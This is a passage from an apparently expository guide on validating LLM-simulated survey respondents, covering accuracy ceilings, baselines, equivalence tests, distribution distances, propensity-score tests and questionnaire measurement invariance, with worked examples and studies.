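Park and colleagues' participants repeated their own GSS answers only 79.5% of the time after two weeks. It seems unreasonable to expect a twin to match people's answers more often than people match their own, so researchers often treat the rate at which people repeat their own answers as an upper limit and divide the twin's accuracy by it.

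The first version of the study, from 2024, reported the widely quoted figure that the twins were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. A later version excluded the 27 overlapping questions and reported 83%, which is the raw accuracy of 65.7% divided by a ceiling of 79.5%. The latest revision, from late 2026, is retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* and uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Twins built from interviews give the right answer 69.4% of the time, and twins built from both interviews and surveys do so 72.8% of the time, which are about 87% and 92% of the ceiling.

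Stanford's project page lists the study by Park and colleagues as a working paper. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, and made the later revisions after it.

Dividing by the ceiling makes it easier to compare questions that people answer with different consistency, but it also hides how often the twins are wrong. These twins scored 92% even though 27 in every hundred of their answers were wrong.

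The ratio can rank a more accurate twin below a less accurate one. If one participant repeats 60% of her answers and her twin gets 54% right, the twin scores 90%. If another participant repeats 90% of his answers and his twin gets 72% right, that twin scores only 80%.

Repeat agreement is also not a strict upper limit on accuracy, so better prediction may still be possible at a score of 100%. For example, if someone answers a question at random each time, with an 80% chance of "agree" and a 20% chance of "disagree", the chance that two of their answers match is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A twin that always answers "agree" would be right 80% of the time and would score 80/68, or 118%.

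The interval between the two surveys also affects the ratio. People change their minds over several years, so a longer interval lowers the ceiling and raises the same twin's score. Two weeks is a fairly strict choice. On 108 of 131 questions, the participants' consistency was higher than the reliability that other researchers had estimated from GSS panels, which question people again after two years.

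### Comparison baselines

An accuracy ceiling is of limited use without a floor. If we predicted that everyone would give the most common answer to each GSS question, we would be right 59.3% of the time, or 75% of the ceiling, without knowing anything about any individual.

| Method | GSS answers correct | Divided by the participants' repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 44% |
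| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twins built from interviews | 69.4% | 87% |
| Supervised classifier | 72.6% | 91% |
| Twins built from interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores about 20 points below the participants' own consistency. Twins built from interviews close half of that gap, and twins built from both sources close two thirds. This is a real achievement, though more modest than 87% or 92% suggests. Simulations given only demographic details, as in many earlier studies, were right 61% of the time in a check on 200 participants, hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer.

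A supervised classifier, a statistical model trained here on real participants' answers, had almost the same accuracy as the best twins. The twins' advantage is that they don't need example answers to learn from, so researchers can use them for questions that nobody has yet answered.

In the economic games, interview twins, built from two-hour interviews, predicted participants' choices no more accurately than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. The latest revision of the study reports an average error of 0.28 for both methods, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.21 for the participants' own repeated choices. Without the average-choice baseline, the twins could seem moderately successful, because one version of the study reports a correlation of 0.66 with the participants' choices after dividing by the ceiling.

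The most useful baseline is often whatever the researcher would use without the simulation. The electricity supplier could use last year's survey, results from a neighbouring region, or a regression on income and housing. For an election, running the same model of the electorate without the language model would show how much the language model adds to the forecast.

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with statistical models and with people's own reports, using profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries. They point out that a regression estimates relationships from the survey data, while the language models were given only each person's characteristics. A language model that does worse than a regression may still be useful where no survey exists, but a supplier that already has a suitable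 survey has little reason to choose the less accurate method.

### A tolerance fixed in advance

Researchers also have to decide how large a difference between the real and synthetic data they will accept. A common mistake is to conclude that the two agree because a significance test found no significant difference. The test can only show whether the data are hard to reconcile with a difference of exactly zero. Data from a small survey may be compatible with both zero and a large difference.

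In the tariff example, real support is 46% among 1,000 respondents and synthetic support is 48%. The supplier decided in advance to accept an error of up to 3 points. If it generated so many synthetic answers that their sampling noise is negligible, the standard error of the gap is just that of the real figure, √(0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The 2-point gap is only 1.3 times as large, so it is not statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points, so a gap of 4 points, which the supplier would not accept, is still quite possible.

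An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. Researchers can claim agreement only if the data rule this out in both directions. In this example, the whole 90% interval has to lie between −3 and 3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. The upper end is 4.6, so the supplier has not shown equivalence.

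| Real respondents | 90% interval for a gap of 2 points | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.2 to 10.2 | No | No |
| 1,000 | −0.6 to 4.6 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

With 10,000 respondents, the difference is statistically significant but small enough to accept. With 100, even a 9-point gap would not be significant. Anyone who treats "no significant difference" as success can therefore make almost any simulation pass by keeping the real survey small.

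The tolerance should depend on the decision. If the supplier will introduce the tariff as long as 45% of households support it, a simulated figure of 48% leaves room for an error of 3 points. If 40% is enough, even an error of 7 points wouldn't change the decision. The supplier should also set the tolerance before seeing the gap between the simulated and real figures, as Chidichimo and colleagues require, because someone who already knows the gap is 2 points can easily persuade themselves that 3 is acceptable.

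A strict tolerance requires a large reference survey. With a tolerance of 3 points, the supplier would need about 750 real respondents to show equivalence even if the observed gap were zero, and about 6,700 if it were 2 points. It would need as many in each group it wants to make a claim about. This is demanding, but simulations often go wrong for particular groups. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found digital twins especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

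## Testing whether answers match, for populations and for individuals

A tolerance of 3 points is easy to apply to a yes-or-no question, which has only one gap to measure. Most survey questions offer more options, so researchers have to combine several gaps into one number, and a simulation can pass under one way of combining them and fail under another.

Suppose the electricity supplier asks households to rate its overnight tariff from 1 (very unattractive) to 5 (very attractive).

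| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real households | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 |
| Synthetic households | 0% | 15% | 55% | 30% | 0% | 3.15 |
| Gap in points | −10 | −5 | +25 | +5 | −15 | 0 |

The two means are identical, but a quarter of the real households gave one of the extreme ratings and no synthetic household did. A supplier that checked only the mean would trust a simulation that leaves out both the enthusiasts and the angry customers.

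### Measures of distance

| Measure | What it measures | Value in the example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | Gap between the two averages | 0 | Only the average matters |
| Mean absolute error | Average gap per option, ignoring its sign | 12 points | All questions have the same number of options |
| Total variation distance | Share of answers that would have to move | 0.30 | The options have no natural order |
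| Wasserstein distance | How far answers would have to move, on average | 0.5 scale points | The answers are ratings or amounts |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | How badly the synthetic shares predict real answers | Infinite | Every option has some synthetic answers |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | How far both sets of shares are from their average | 0.33 | Some options may be empty |

The absolute gaps in the example add up to 60 points. Total variation distance is half that sum, while mean absolute error is the sum divided by the number of options. A question with ten options and the same 60 points of error would have a mean absolute error of only 6 points, though just as many answers would be wrong.

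Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, accounts for how far apart the options are. To calculate it, researchers compare the share of answers at or below each rating. For ratings 1 to 4, these cumulative shares are 10, 30, 60 and 85% in the real data and 0, 15, 70 and 100% in the simulation. The gaps are 10, 15, 10 and 15 points, which add up to 50, or half a scale point per household. If a simulation's only error were to give 10% of households a 4 instead of a 5, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.1. If it gave them a 1 instead of a 5, the distance would be 0.4. Total variation distance would be 0.10 in both cases. Wasserstein distance makes no sense for options without an order, such as the names of rival suppliers, because it would depend on the order in which they were listed.

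Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies each real share by the logarithm of the real share divided by the synthetic share, then adds up the results. In the example, rating 1 requires dividing 10% by zero, so the total is infinite. It would be infinite even if only one real household in a thousand had chosen that rating. Researchers often replace each zero with a small share, but the result then depends on the share they choose. In the example, it is 0.49 with a share of 1% and 1.62 with a share of 0.01%. Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the problem by comparing both sets of shares with their average, which is above zero for every option that anyone chose. Researchers who use it need to name the base of the logarithm, since the example gives 0.33 with natural logarithms and 0.40 with base 2.

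A single distance can't show how a simulated distribution differs from the real one. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) therefore reports the differences in mean and standard deviation alongside a Wasserstein distance. In the tariff example, the mean is right but the standard deviation is 0.65 instead of 1.19, so the main error is too little spread. The paper also tries to predict these errors before the simulation is run, using the question's wording and the respondents' demographics. Its best regression explained 69% of the variation in errors in the spread, but only 27% of the variation in errors in the mean.

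Correlations calculated across different questions can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Across the country averages for all questions, the correlation between real and simulated values was 0.82. Much of this arose because questions with longer scales had higher averages, which a simulation reproduces just by answering on the right scale. When Wang calculated the correlation separately for each question, the median was 0.44. A correlation also doesn't show whether answers are too high or too low overall, and the simulated answers were too high on average in every country.

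### Errors in census tables

Researchers who build synthetic populations from census tables often compare counts rather than shares. Total absolute error is the sum of the absolute differences between synthetic and real counts across all cells. Dividing it by the number of households gives the standardised absolute error, which is twice the total variation distance if both tables have the same total.

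In the census tract of 400 households described earlier, iterative proportional fitting estimated that 14 of the larger households had no car. If a full count found 30, every cell of the two-by-two table would be wrong by 16 households. The total absolute error would be 64 and the standardised absolute error 0.16.

An error of 16 households is more serious in a small cell than in a large one. A Z-score allows for this by dividing the error in a cell's share by the standard error of that share in a random sample of the same size:

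Z = (synthetic share − real share) / √(real share × (1 − real share) / number of households)

The Z-score is −3.0 for the larger households without a car and −1.6 for one-person households with a car, where the count is 154 against a real count of 170. Chance rarely produces scores beyond about 2 in either direction, so only the first error stands out. Voas and Williamson discussed measures of this kind in their 2001 study of goodness of fit for synthetic microdata. Like any test against zero error, a Z-score becomes very large for trivial errors if the population is big enough. It is also undefined for a cell whose real count is zero.

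### Matches that follow from the inputs

A small distance between a simulated figure and the real one is evidence of accuracy only if the simulation could have got the figure wrong. Fitted totals, such as the tract's, have zero error by construction, so including more fitted tables lowers the average error across a synthetic population's tables.

With synthetic respondents, it can be harder to see which figures are inputs. THESEUS, the most elaborate of four experiments by Morris and colleagues, began with 1,000 people from census records. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 earlier interviews assigned each person a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote. The language model GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions. Finally, the researchers weighted the simulated people so that their demographics and political attitudes matched real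 totals.

This simulation came close to real polls on approval of President Trump and on voting for Congress. The researchers report that party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variance in both. Once the simulated electorate has the right number of Republicans, the language model can therefore come close to the polls using little more than the fact that Republicans tend to approve of Trump. The prompt also suggested that "don't know" answers should make up 2–5% of responses to familiar questions and 18–35% for obscure policies. A realistic share of undecided people would therefore be weak evidence that the model can predict who is undecided.

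### Fit across many questions

The remaining 14 questions were a harder test, and the average error across all 16 was 6.6 points. The largest error, the 12.8 points mentioned earlier, was on a question about how much people had heard about American military action in Venezuela. These are mean absolute errors across a question's answer options, so they understate the contrast between the five-option question about Venezuela and the three-option question about Trump. About 32% of the synthetic answers about Venezuela would have to change to match the real ones, compared with about 3% of those about Trump.

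To judge how much of the error was chance, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from their real interviews and measured how much each sample's answers differed from the full set's. The simulation was nearly as close to the full set as a real poll of that size on the two familiar questions, but much further away on most of the others. An earlier experiment in the series covered 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology. Its mean absolute error was 14.5 points across 305 answer options. On an average question, about 43% of the simulated answers would have to move to a different option to match the real distribution.

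One company's questions can't establish how well language models do in general. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice answers, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. They told each of 45 models which group had answered a question and compared the model's predicted shares with the real ones. Most of the models stated percentages for the whole group, so the benchmark tests knowledge of populations rather than the simulation of separate people. The score is based on total variation distance (TVD):

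Score = 100 × (1 − TVD from the model to the real answers / TVD from equal shares to the real answers)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than equal shares for every option scores 0. In the tariff example, equal shares of 20% would be 0.15 from the real ratings, while the synthetic ratings are 0.30 away. The synthetic ratings would therefore score −100, even though their mean is exactly right and the mean of the equal shares is not. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, which prevents extreme scores on questions where people are evenly split.

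Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.6 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Claude's scores varied widely between datasets, from 67 on American opinion polls to 5.5 on choices between gambles and −38 on one set of moral dilemmas. A good score on polls is therefore little reason to trust a model to simulate people's choices. Larger models generally did better, but letting models reason before answering made little difference.

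The models in these results date from 2025 or earlier. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on economic games and a personality questionnaire. They used Wasserstein distance to measure how far the models' answers were from the human answers, and resampled the human answers to get a floor for comparison. The best model on each task had a distance that was, on average, 4.6 times the floor. The two benchmarks use different data and measures, so comparing their scores can't show how much models have improved.

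### Individual accuracy and cancelling errors

A population can have the right totals even if many of its members have the wrong answers. Suppose 460 of 1,000 households support the tariff, and the supplier tries three ways of predicting each household's answer.

| Prediction | Predicted support | Households predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Every household opposes the tariff | 0% | 54% |
| A random 46% of households support it | 46% | About 50% |
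| A simulation wrong about 150 supporters and 150 opponents | 46% | 70% |

The first prediction gets more households right than the second, but it is useless for estimating support, which the second estimates perfectly. Choosing each person's most likely answer raises accuracy but eliminates less common answers. This helps explain why a model can rank high on one test and low on the other. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, ranked second of 20 for distributions and 18th for individuals. GPT 5.6 Sol ranked 11th for distributions and fourth for individuals.

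In Morris and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4o-mini's estimate of Trump's approval was off by only about four points, even though it misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of him as supporters. Errors in the opposite direction must have cancelled out many of these. THESEUS had a similar problem with groups, because it pulled both parties towards an even split. Its average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, about twice its error for the whole population.

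Wang's European simulation shows that simulated averages can resemble real ones even when the simulation predicts individuals' answers poorly. Within a country, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers was below 0.03, whereas a regression on five demographic variables reached 0.21. The simulated country averages were also less useful than they seemed, with a typical error of 18% of the scale, compared with about 6% when using the average of a country's neighbours. These results come from two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

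Accuracy figures from different surveys are hard to compare, because they depend on how many options each question has and how evenly people divide between them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *SocioBench*, found accuracies of only 30–40% using surveys from more than 30 countries. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports 59% for the best language model on the US General Social Survey, but a simple lookup by demographic group was just as accurate, and a logistic regression reached 62%.

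*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict a person's views on some subjects from their views on others. The data came from about 600 participants in a Taiwanese survey conducted after the 2024 elections. The prompts gave each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and the models had to predict their answers to 14 others.

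| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest using demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

A random forest is a statistical model that combines many decision trees. This one was trained on data from about 960 other participants, while the language models had no such training. Ku and colleagues emphasise that Qwen still reached about 90% of the forest's accuracy. However, always choosing the most common answer would have been 46.6% accurate. Qwen improved on that by 5.5 points and the forest by 11.7, so Qwen gained less than half as much from the same information. The prompts also included the share of the population giving each answer, so a model could have matched the 46.6% by choosing the largest share each time.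 For the same reason, a realistic overall distribution would not have demonstrated any skill.

Averaged over the three models, accuracy ranged from 67% on which party would best improve welfare to 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. The Taiwan question has an eleven-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, but the random forest got 56% on the same scale. The researchers suspected that safety training made the models evasive on this sensitive subject. When they removed that training, one model's accuracy on the question rose from 12% to 18.5%, but another's fell from 28% to 19%.

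### Whether richer profiles help

Richer profiles help most when they include a person's own answers to closely related questions and the model using them is large and general-purpose. *BehaviorBench* gives the clearest comparison between models, using a 50-question personality questionnaire. Each model predicted a person's answer to a question, first from demographics and then from that person's other 49 answers.

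| Model | Correct from demographics | Correct from the other 49 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 32.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.3% | 37.2% |
| Centaur-70B | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Socrates-Llama3-8B-SFT | 24.0% | 24.0% |

The extra answers made no difference to the last of these, a small model trained on social-science survey data. The large general-purpose models gained 16 to 18 points. This questionnaire is a favourable case because it measures only five traits, so several of the other answers concern the same trait as the missing one.

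Gains are much smaller when the profile covers different subjects. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel whose members answer surveys year after year. In one task, they predicted 500 people's answers to the panel's regular surveys in 2023 from their background and their earlier answers to one-off surveys. The models never saw how a person had answered the same regular survey before. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

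| Information about the person | Correct answers | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.53 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| Background, summary and the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.31 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also improved with richer profiles, and Gemini did best overall with 53.6%. In the reverse task, predicting answers to one-off surveys, accuracy was 44.5% with no profile and 46.7% at best. The models were most accurate on questions where people largely agree and for people with common opinions.

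In both tasks, the distributions improved much more than individual accuracy. Part of the improvement in the distributions may not depend on information about the people described. A model that receives an identical question 500 times will often repeat the same answer, so almost any variation between prompts can spread its answers out. Shuffling the profiles between people would test this. If the distribution stayed just as good, the match would not depend on giving each person the right profile.

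Jia and colleagues left out the most common answer as a baseline because nobody would know it before conducting the survey. That is a good reason not to rely on it in practice, but a validation study already has the real answers and can calculate it. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether 53.6% is better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer.

Additional facts can also make a simulation worse. In their second experiment, Morris and colleagues added people's voting records and their opinion of Trump's tariffs, had the model reason step by step, and switched to GPT-5. The estimates for the congressional vote improved, but those for Trump's approval got worse. In THESEUS, step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Giving the simulated people current news increased the error on most questions, because the model used the news summary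 as a guide to how everyone should answer.

For the small models in Wang's study, nearly all the benefit of adding profile information came from naming the country. Adding it to age and gender raised the typical correlation between real and simulated country averages from −0.03 to 0.52 for Qwen 2.5-7B, and more detailed profiles brought no consistent further gain. Information about household income even made the answers to questions about income less accurate. The only change that improved predictions for individuals was describing the ends of the answer scale in words instead of giving only numbers, which raised the typical correlation from 0.01 to 0.08 on a subset of 22 questions.

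## Testing relationships between variables

A simulation can reproduce the share of people who give each answer to every question in a survey and still be wrong about how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of a population are graduates and half support a new policy. These two figures do not determine how many graduates support the policy.

| Relationship | Graduates who support the policy | Graduates who oppose it | Other supporters | Other opponents | Correlation |
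|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Moderate | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% | 0.4 |
| Almost perfect | 48% | 2% | 2% | 48% | 0.92 |

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. When two yes-or-no variables both split evenly, as here, the correlation equals the difference in support between the two groups. In the moderate relationship, 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates support the policy, so the correlation is 0.4. In the almost perfect one, 96% of graduates and 4% of non-graduates support it, so the correlation is 0.92.

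If the real relationship is moderate, a simulation with no relationship still has zero error on education and support separately. The error appears only when researchers compare the four combinations of education and support, where the total variation distance is 0.20. For a simulation with the almost perfect relationship, the distance is 0.26. Comparing whole tables soon becomes impossible as questions are added, because ten questions with five options each have nearly ten million combinations of answers, and almost all of them would be empty in any real survey. Researchers therefore compare summaries of the joint distribution, though each summary can miss some differences.

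### The strength and pattern of correlations

The simplest method is to calculate the correlation between every pair of variables, in both the real and the synthetic data, and average the absolute differences. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) did this for 2,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. Two language models received each person's background and three examples of other people's real answers, then generated 19 values for the person, on subjects such as trust, well-being and income. This gives 171 pairs of variables. Before calculating the correlations, Robinson subtracted each country's average from the answers, because differences between rich and poor countries could make income and trust look related even if they were unrelated among people in the same country.

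| Data | Average strength of correlations, ignoring sign | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 0.193 | |
| Zero for every pair | 0 | 0.193 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one person per request | 0.360 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ten people per request | 0.459 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one person per request | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ten people per request | 0.596 | 0.415 |

Even at their best, the models' correlations were hardly closer to the real ones than if we had assumed that every correlation was zero. But when the models answered for ten people at once, they still ranked the 171 pairs of variables in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. Multiplying all the correlations by the best single factor reduced the average error to about 0.10, so most of the error was exaggeration. Finding that factor requires the real correlations, so rescaling is a way to diagnose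 the error rather than correct it. A researcher could use such simulated data to guess which of several attitudes is most closely related to trust, but not to estimate how much trust rises with income.

When researchers ask a model for dozens of respondents in one request, it generates each person's answers by continuing a text that includes the previous people's answers. To test whether this affects correlations, Robinson wrote the body mass index and daily minutes spent sitting for nine people and had Qwen generate only the tenth. When high values of one variable went with high values of the other among the nine, the correlation among the people Qwen generated was 0.96. When the same values were paired the opposite way, it was −0.67.

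Generating ten people per request also made the distributions of single variables more accurate in all six combinations of model and dataset that Robinson compared. A researcher who checked only those distributions would therefore choose the method that does more damage to the relationships between variables.

### Regression coefficients and overlapping intervals

Most social research relies on regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one variable when others stay the same. Making the correlations in synthetic data more accurate can make regression results less accurate. Robinson adjusted synthetic data on income and work in Massachusetts to improve the correlations, but in the Qwen data the average error in the regression coefficients rose from 0.032 to 0.124. The same adjustment improved the regressions in some other datasets. The safest test is to run the planned regression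 on both real and synthetic data, then compare the sign and size of each coefficient.

Each coefficient has a margin of error, so researchers also compare confidence intervals. Karr and colleagues proposed a measure of their overlap in 2006:

Overlap = ½ × (length of shared part / length of real interval + length of shared part / length of synthetic interval)

Interval overlap is 1 if the two intervals are identical and 0 if they do not meet. Suppose the gap in support between graduates and non-graduates is 0.40 in a real survey and 0.46 in a simulated one, and each survey has equal numbers of the two groups.

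| Real respondents | Synthetic respondents | Real 95% interval | Synthetic 95% interval | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.12 to 0.68 | 0.18 to 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 0.391 to 0.409 | 0.451 to 0.469 | 0 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.451 to 0.469 | 0.55 |

The simulation has the same error in every row, so the overlap reflects both the size of the error and whether the real data can reveal it. Two real surveys of equal size would have an average overlap of about 0.71. The 0.66 for samples of 400 is therefore close to what we would expect from a second real survey, and the 0.89 for samples of 40 comes mostly from wide intervals.

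The measure also works badly when the samples differ greatly in size. In the last row, the overlap would still be 0.55 even if the synthetic gap were exactly right, because a very short interval cannot cover much of a long one. Researchers who use the measure with language models should generate about as many synthetic respondents as there are real ones.

### Telling real records from synthetic ones

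A statistical agency that releases a synthetic file cannot foresee every regression its users will run. It can instead test whether a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, can tell the synthetic records from the real ones. If the two files have the same joint distribution, it should do no better than guessing. Snoke and colleagues developed the usual version of this test in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (2016), building on earlier work by Woo and others. It has three steps:

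1. Combine the real and synthetic records in one file, and label each record as real or synthetic.
2. Train a classifier to estimate, from the answers alone, the probability that each record is synthetic. This probability is the record's propensity score.
3. Measure how far the scores are from the overall share of synthetic records.

The result is the propensity score mean-squared error, or pMSE:

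pMSE = (1/N) × Σ (p̂ᵢ − c)²

Here N is the total number of records, p̂ᵢ is the score of record i, and c is the share of records that are synthetic. If half the records are synthetic, the pMSE is 0 when every record scores 0.5, and 0.25 when the classifier identifies every record with certainty.

Suppose we combine 100 real people from the population with the moderate relationship and 100 synthetic people from the one with no relationship. The combined file has 60 graduates who support the policy, 25 of them synthetic, so each scores 25/60, or 0.42. It has 40 graduates who oppose the policy, 25 of them synthetic, so each scores 25/40, or 0.625. For non-graduates the scores are reversed, with 0.42 for the 60 who oppose the policy and 0.625 for the 40 who support it. The pMSE is (120 × 0.083² + 80 × 0.125²) / 200, or 0.0104.

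To judge that figure, we need to know what a correct generator would score, since chance alone makes two samples slightly different. *Assessing, visualizing and improving the utility of synthetic data* (2021) gives the expected value for classifiers with a fixed number of parameters:

Expected pMSE = df × c × (1 − c)² / N

In the example, df is 3 because the classifier estimates one parameter each for education, support and their combination, in addition to the intercept. The expected pMSE is 0.0019, and the observed value is 5.6 times as large. *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms* (2019) calls the ratio of observed to expected pMSE the pMSE ratio and treats a value near 1 as the sign of a good generator.

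The formula applies to generators fitted to the same real records. A language model is not fitted to them, so the expected value must also include the chance error of the real sample. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, the expected value doubles to 0.0038 and the ratio falls to 2.8.

The result also depends on the classifier. A logistic regression that used education and support, but not their combination, would score every record 0.5, because the real and synthetic people have the same marginal distributions. The pMSE would be 0, the best possible result, even though the synthetic file has lost the relationship completely. More flexible classifiers, such as decision trees, can find combinations by themselves, but they can also memorise chance features of the records. The formula for the expected pMSE doesn't hold for these classifiers, and *General and specific utility measures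 for synthetic data* recommends estimating it by resampling.

A pMSE reported without its expected value therefore means little. *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) cites an average pMSE of 0.009 as evidence that its synthetic versions of an American youth health survey are of high quality. The example above has a pMSE of 0.0104, only slightly higher, although it contains no trace of the relationship. Whether 0.009 is good depends on how many records the files held and how many parameters the classifier had.

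Classifiers can easily distinguish language models' output from real data. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about change at work, engagement and job performance. They had 37 models answer as 100 of these employees, using profiles that included details such as age, role and sector. A simple classifier distinguished every model's answers from the human ones. The median AUC was 0.99, meaning that the classifier would rate a random synthetic record as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

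Even when a classifier easily tells simulated data from real data, researchers still don't know which conclusions would be wrong. A model that never uses the ends of an answer scale is easy to detect but might still rank the relationships correctly. *Guidelines for Producing Useful Synthetic Data* (2017) points out that if the classifier is a regression, its coefficients help to locate the differences. For example, a large coefficient on the interaction between education and support would show that the simulation gets their relationship wrong.

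### Statistical control samples

Chidichimo and colleagues' benchmark includes two synthetic samples made without a language model, which help show what a test can detect. One draws each answer separately from the real frequencies for that question, so it has the right marginal distributions but no relationships between answers. The other uses a Gaussian copula, which converts real answers to ranks, places the ranks on a bell curve and estimates the correlations between them. It then draws new sets of values with those correlations and converts them back into answers with the real frequencies.

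Chidichimo and colleagues applied both methods to a questionnaire on five personality traits. Both samples closely matched the distribution of answers to each question, so tests of single questions could not have separated them. But the average error in the correlations between traits was 0.040 for the copula and 0.170 for the sample of independent answers. Researchers can compare language models' errors on the same questionnaire with these two figures. A model with an error near 0.170 reproduces the correlations no better than if its answers were unrelated to one another.

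Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a copula as a competing method. They scored every sample from 0 to 1 on a weighted combination of distributions, correlations, reliability, group differences and one indirect effect.

| Source of answers for the 100 employees | Score |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| The 100 employees' own answers | 0.89 |

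The copula was fitted to real answers to the same questions, and the models did not have those answers. Performing as well as the copula is therefore a respectable result for models meant to be used where no survey exists.

The researchers also trained regressions on the synthetic answers and used them to predict the answers of real people. The average R², the share of variation a regression explains, was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for regressions trained on human answers. A negative value means predicting the average answer for everyone would have been more accurate.

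### Questionnaires that measure a trait

Psychologists usually measure a trait by asking several related questions, called items, and adding up the answers. This makes sense only if the items correlate in the expected way. Factor analysis tests this by treating each answer as partly the result of an underlying trait. An item's loading is the strength of its link to the trait. Researchers test synthetic respondents by fitting the same model to human and synthetic answers and comparing the loadings.

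A common measure of similarity is Tucker's congruence:

φ = Σ(human loading × synthetic loading) / √(Σ human loading² × Σ synthetic loading²)

The congruence coefficient φ measures only whether the human and simulated loadings are in proportion. If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 among humans and exactly half those values in the simulation, φ is 1. It also tends to be high when all the loadings are positive and similar in size. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore calculated how high φ would be if they shuffled the items at random. On a standard questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models had a φ within the range that shuffling produced.

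Similar loadings are not enough if researchers want to compare average scores. A synthetic respondent with moderate anxiety might tick "often" where a person with the same anxiety would tick "sometimes". Measurement invariance means that the same level of the trait leads to the same answers in both groups. Researchers fit one model to humans and synthetic respondents together, then add requirements one at a time:

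- The same items belong to the same traits.
- The loadings are equal.
- People and synthetic respondents move from one answer option to the next at the same level of the trait.

If requiring the groups to match in some respect makes the model fit clearly worse, the groups differ in that respect. According to Chidichimo and colleagues, Shen and Han found that synthetic patients' answers to depression and anxiety questionnaires failed the test needed to compare averages, even though the answers were highly consistent. A higher average depression score among synthetic patients might then reflect only how they use the scale.

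Researchers sometimes can't test invariance because synthetic respondents never choose some of the options that people use. On one immigration question in the European Social Survey, people used all eleven points from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10. No statistical method can estimate where synthetic respondents would switch from 2 to 3 if none of them chose either. All nine models in the benchmark left out options that people used, so the researchers could not test invariance on these questions. They count the missing options as a failure in their own right.

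Very high internal consistency can also be a fault. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised answers depends on the number of items, m, and their average correlation, r̄:

α = m × r̄ / (1 + (m − 1) × r̄)

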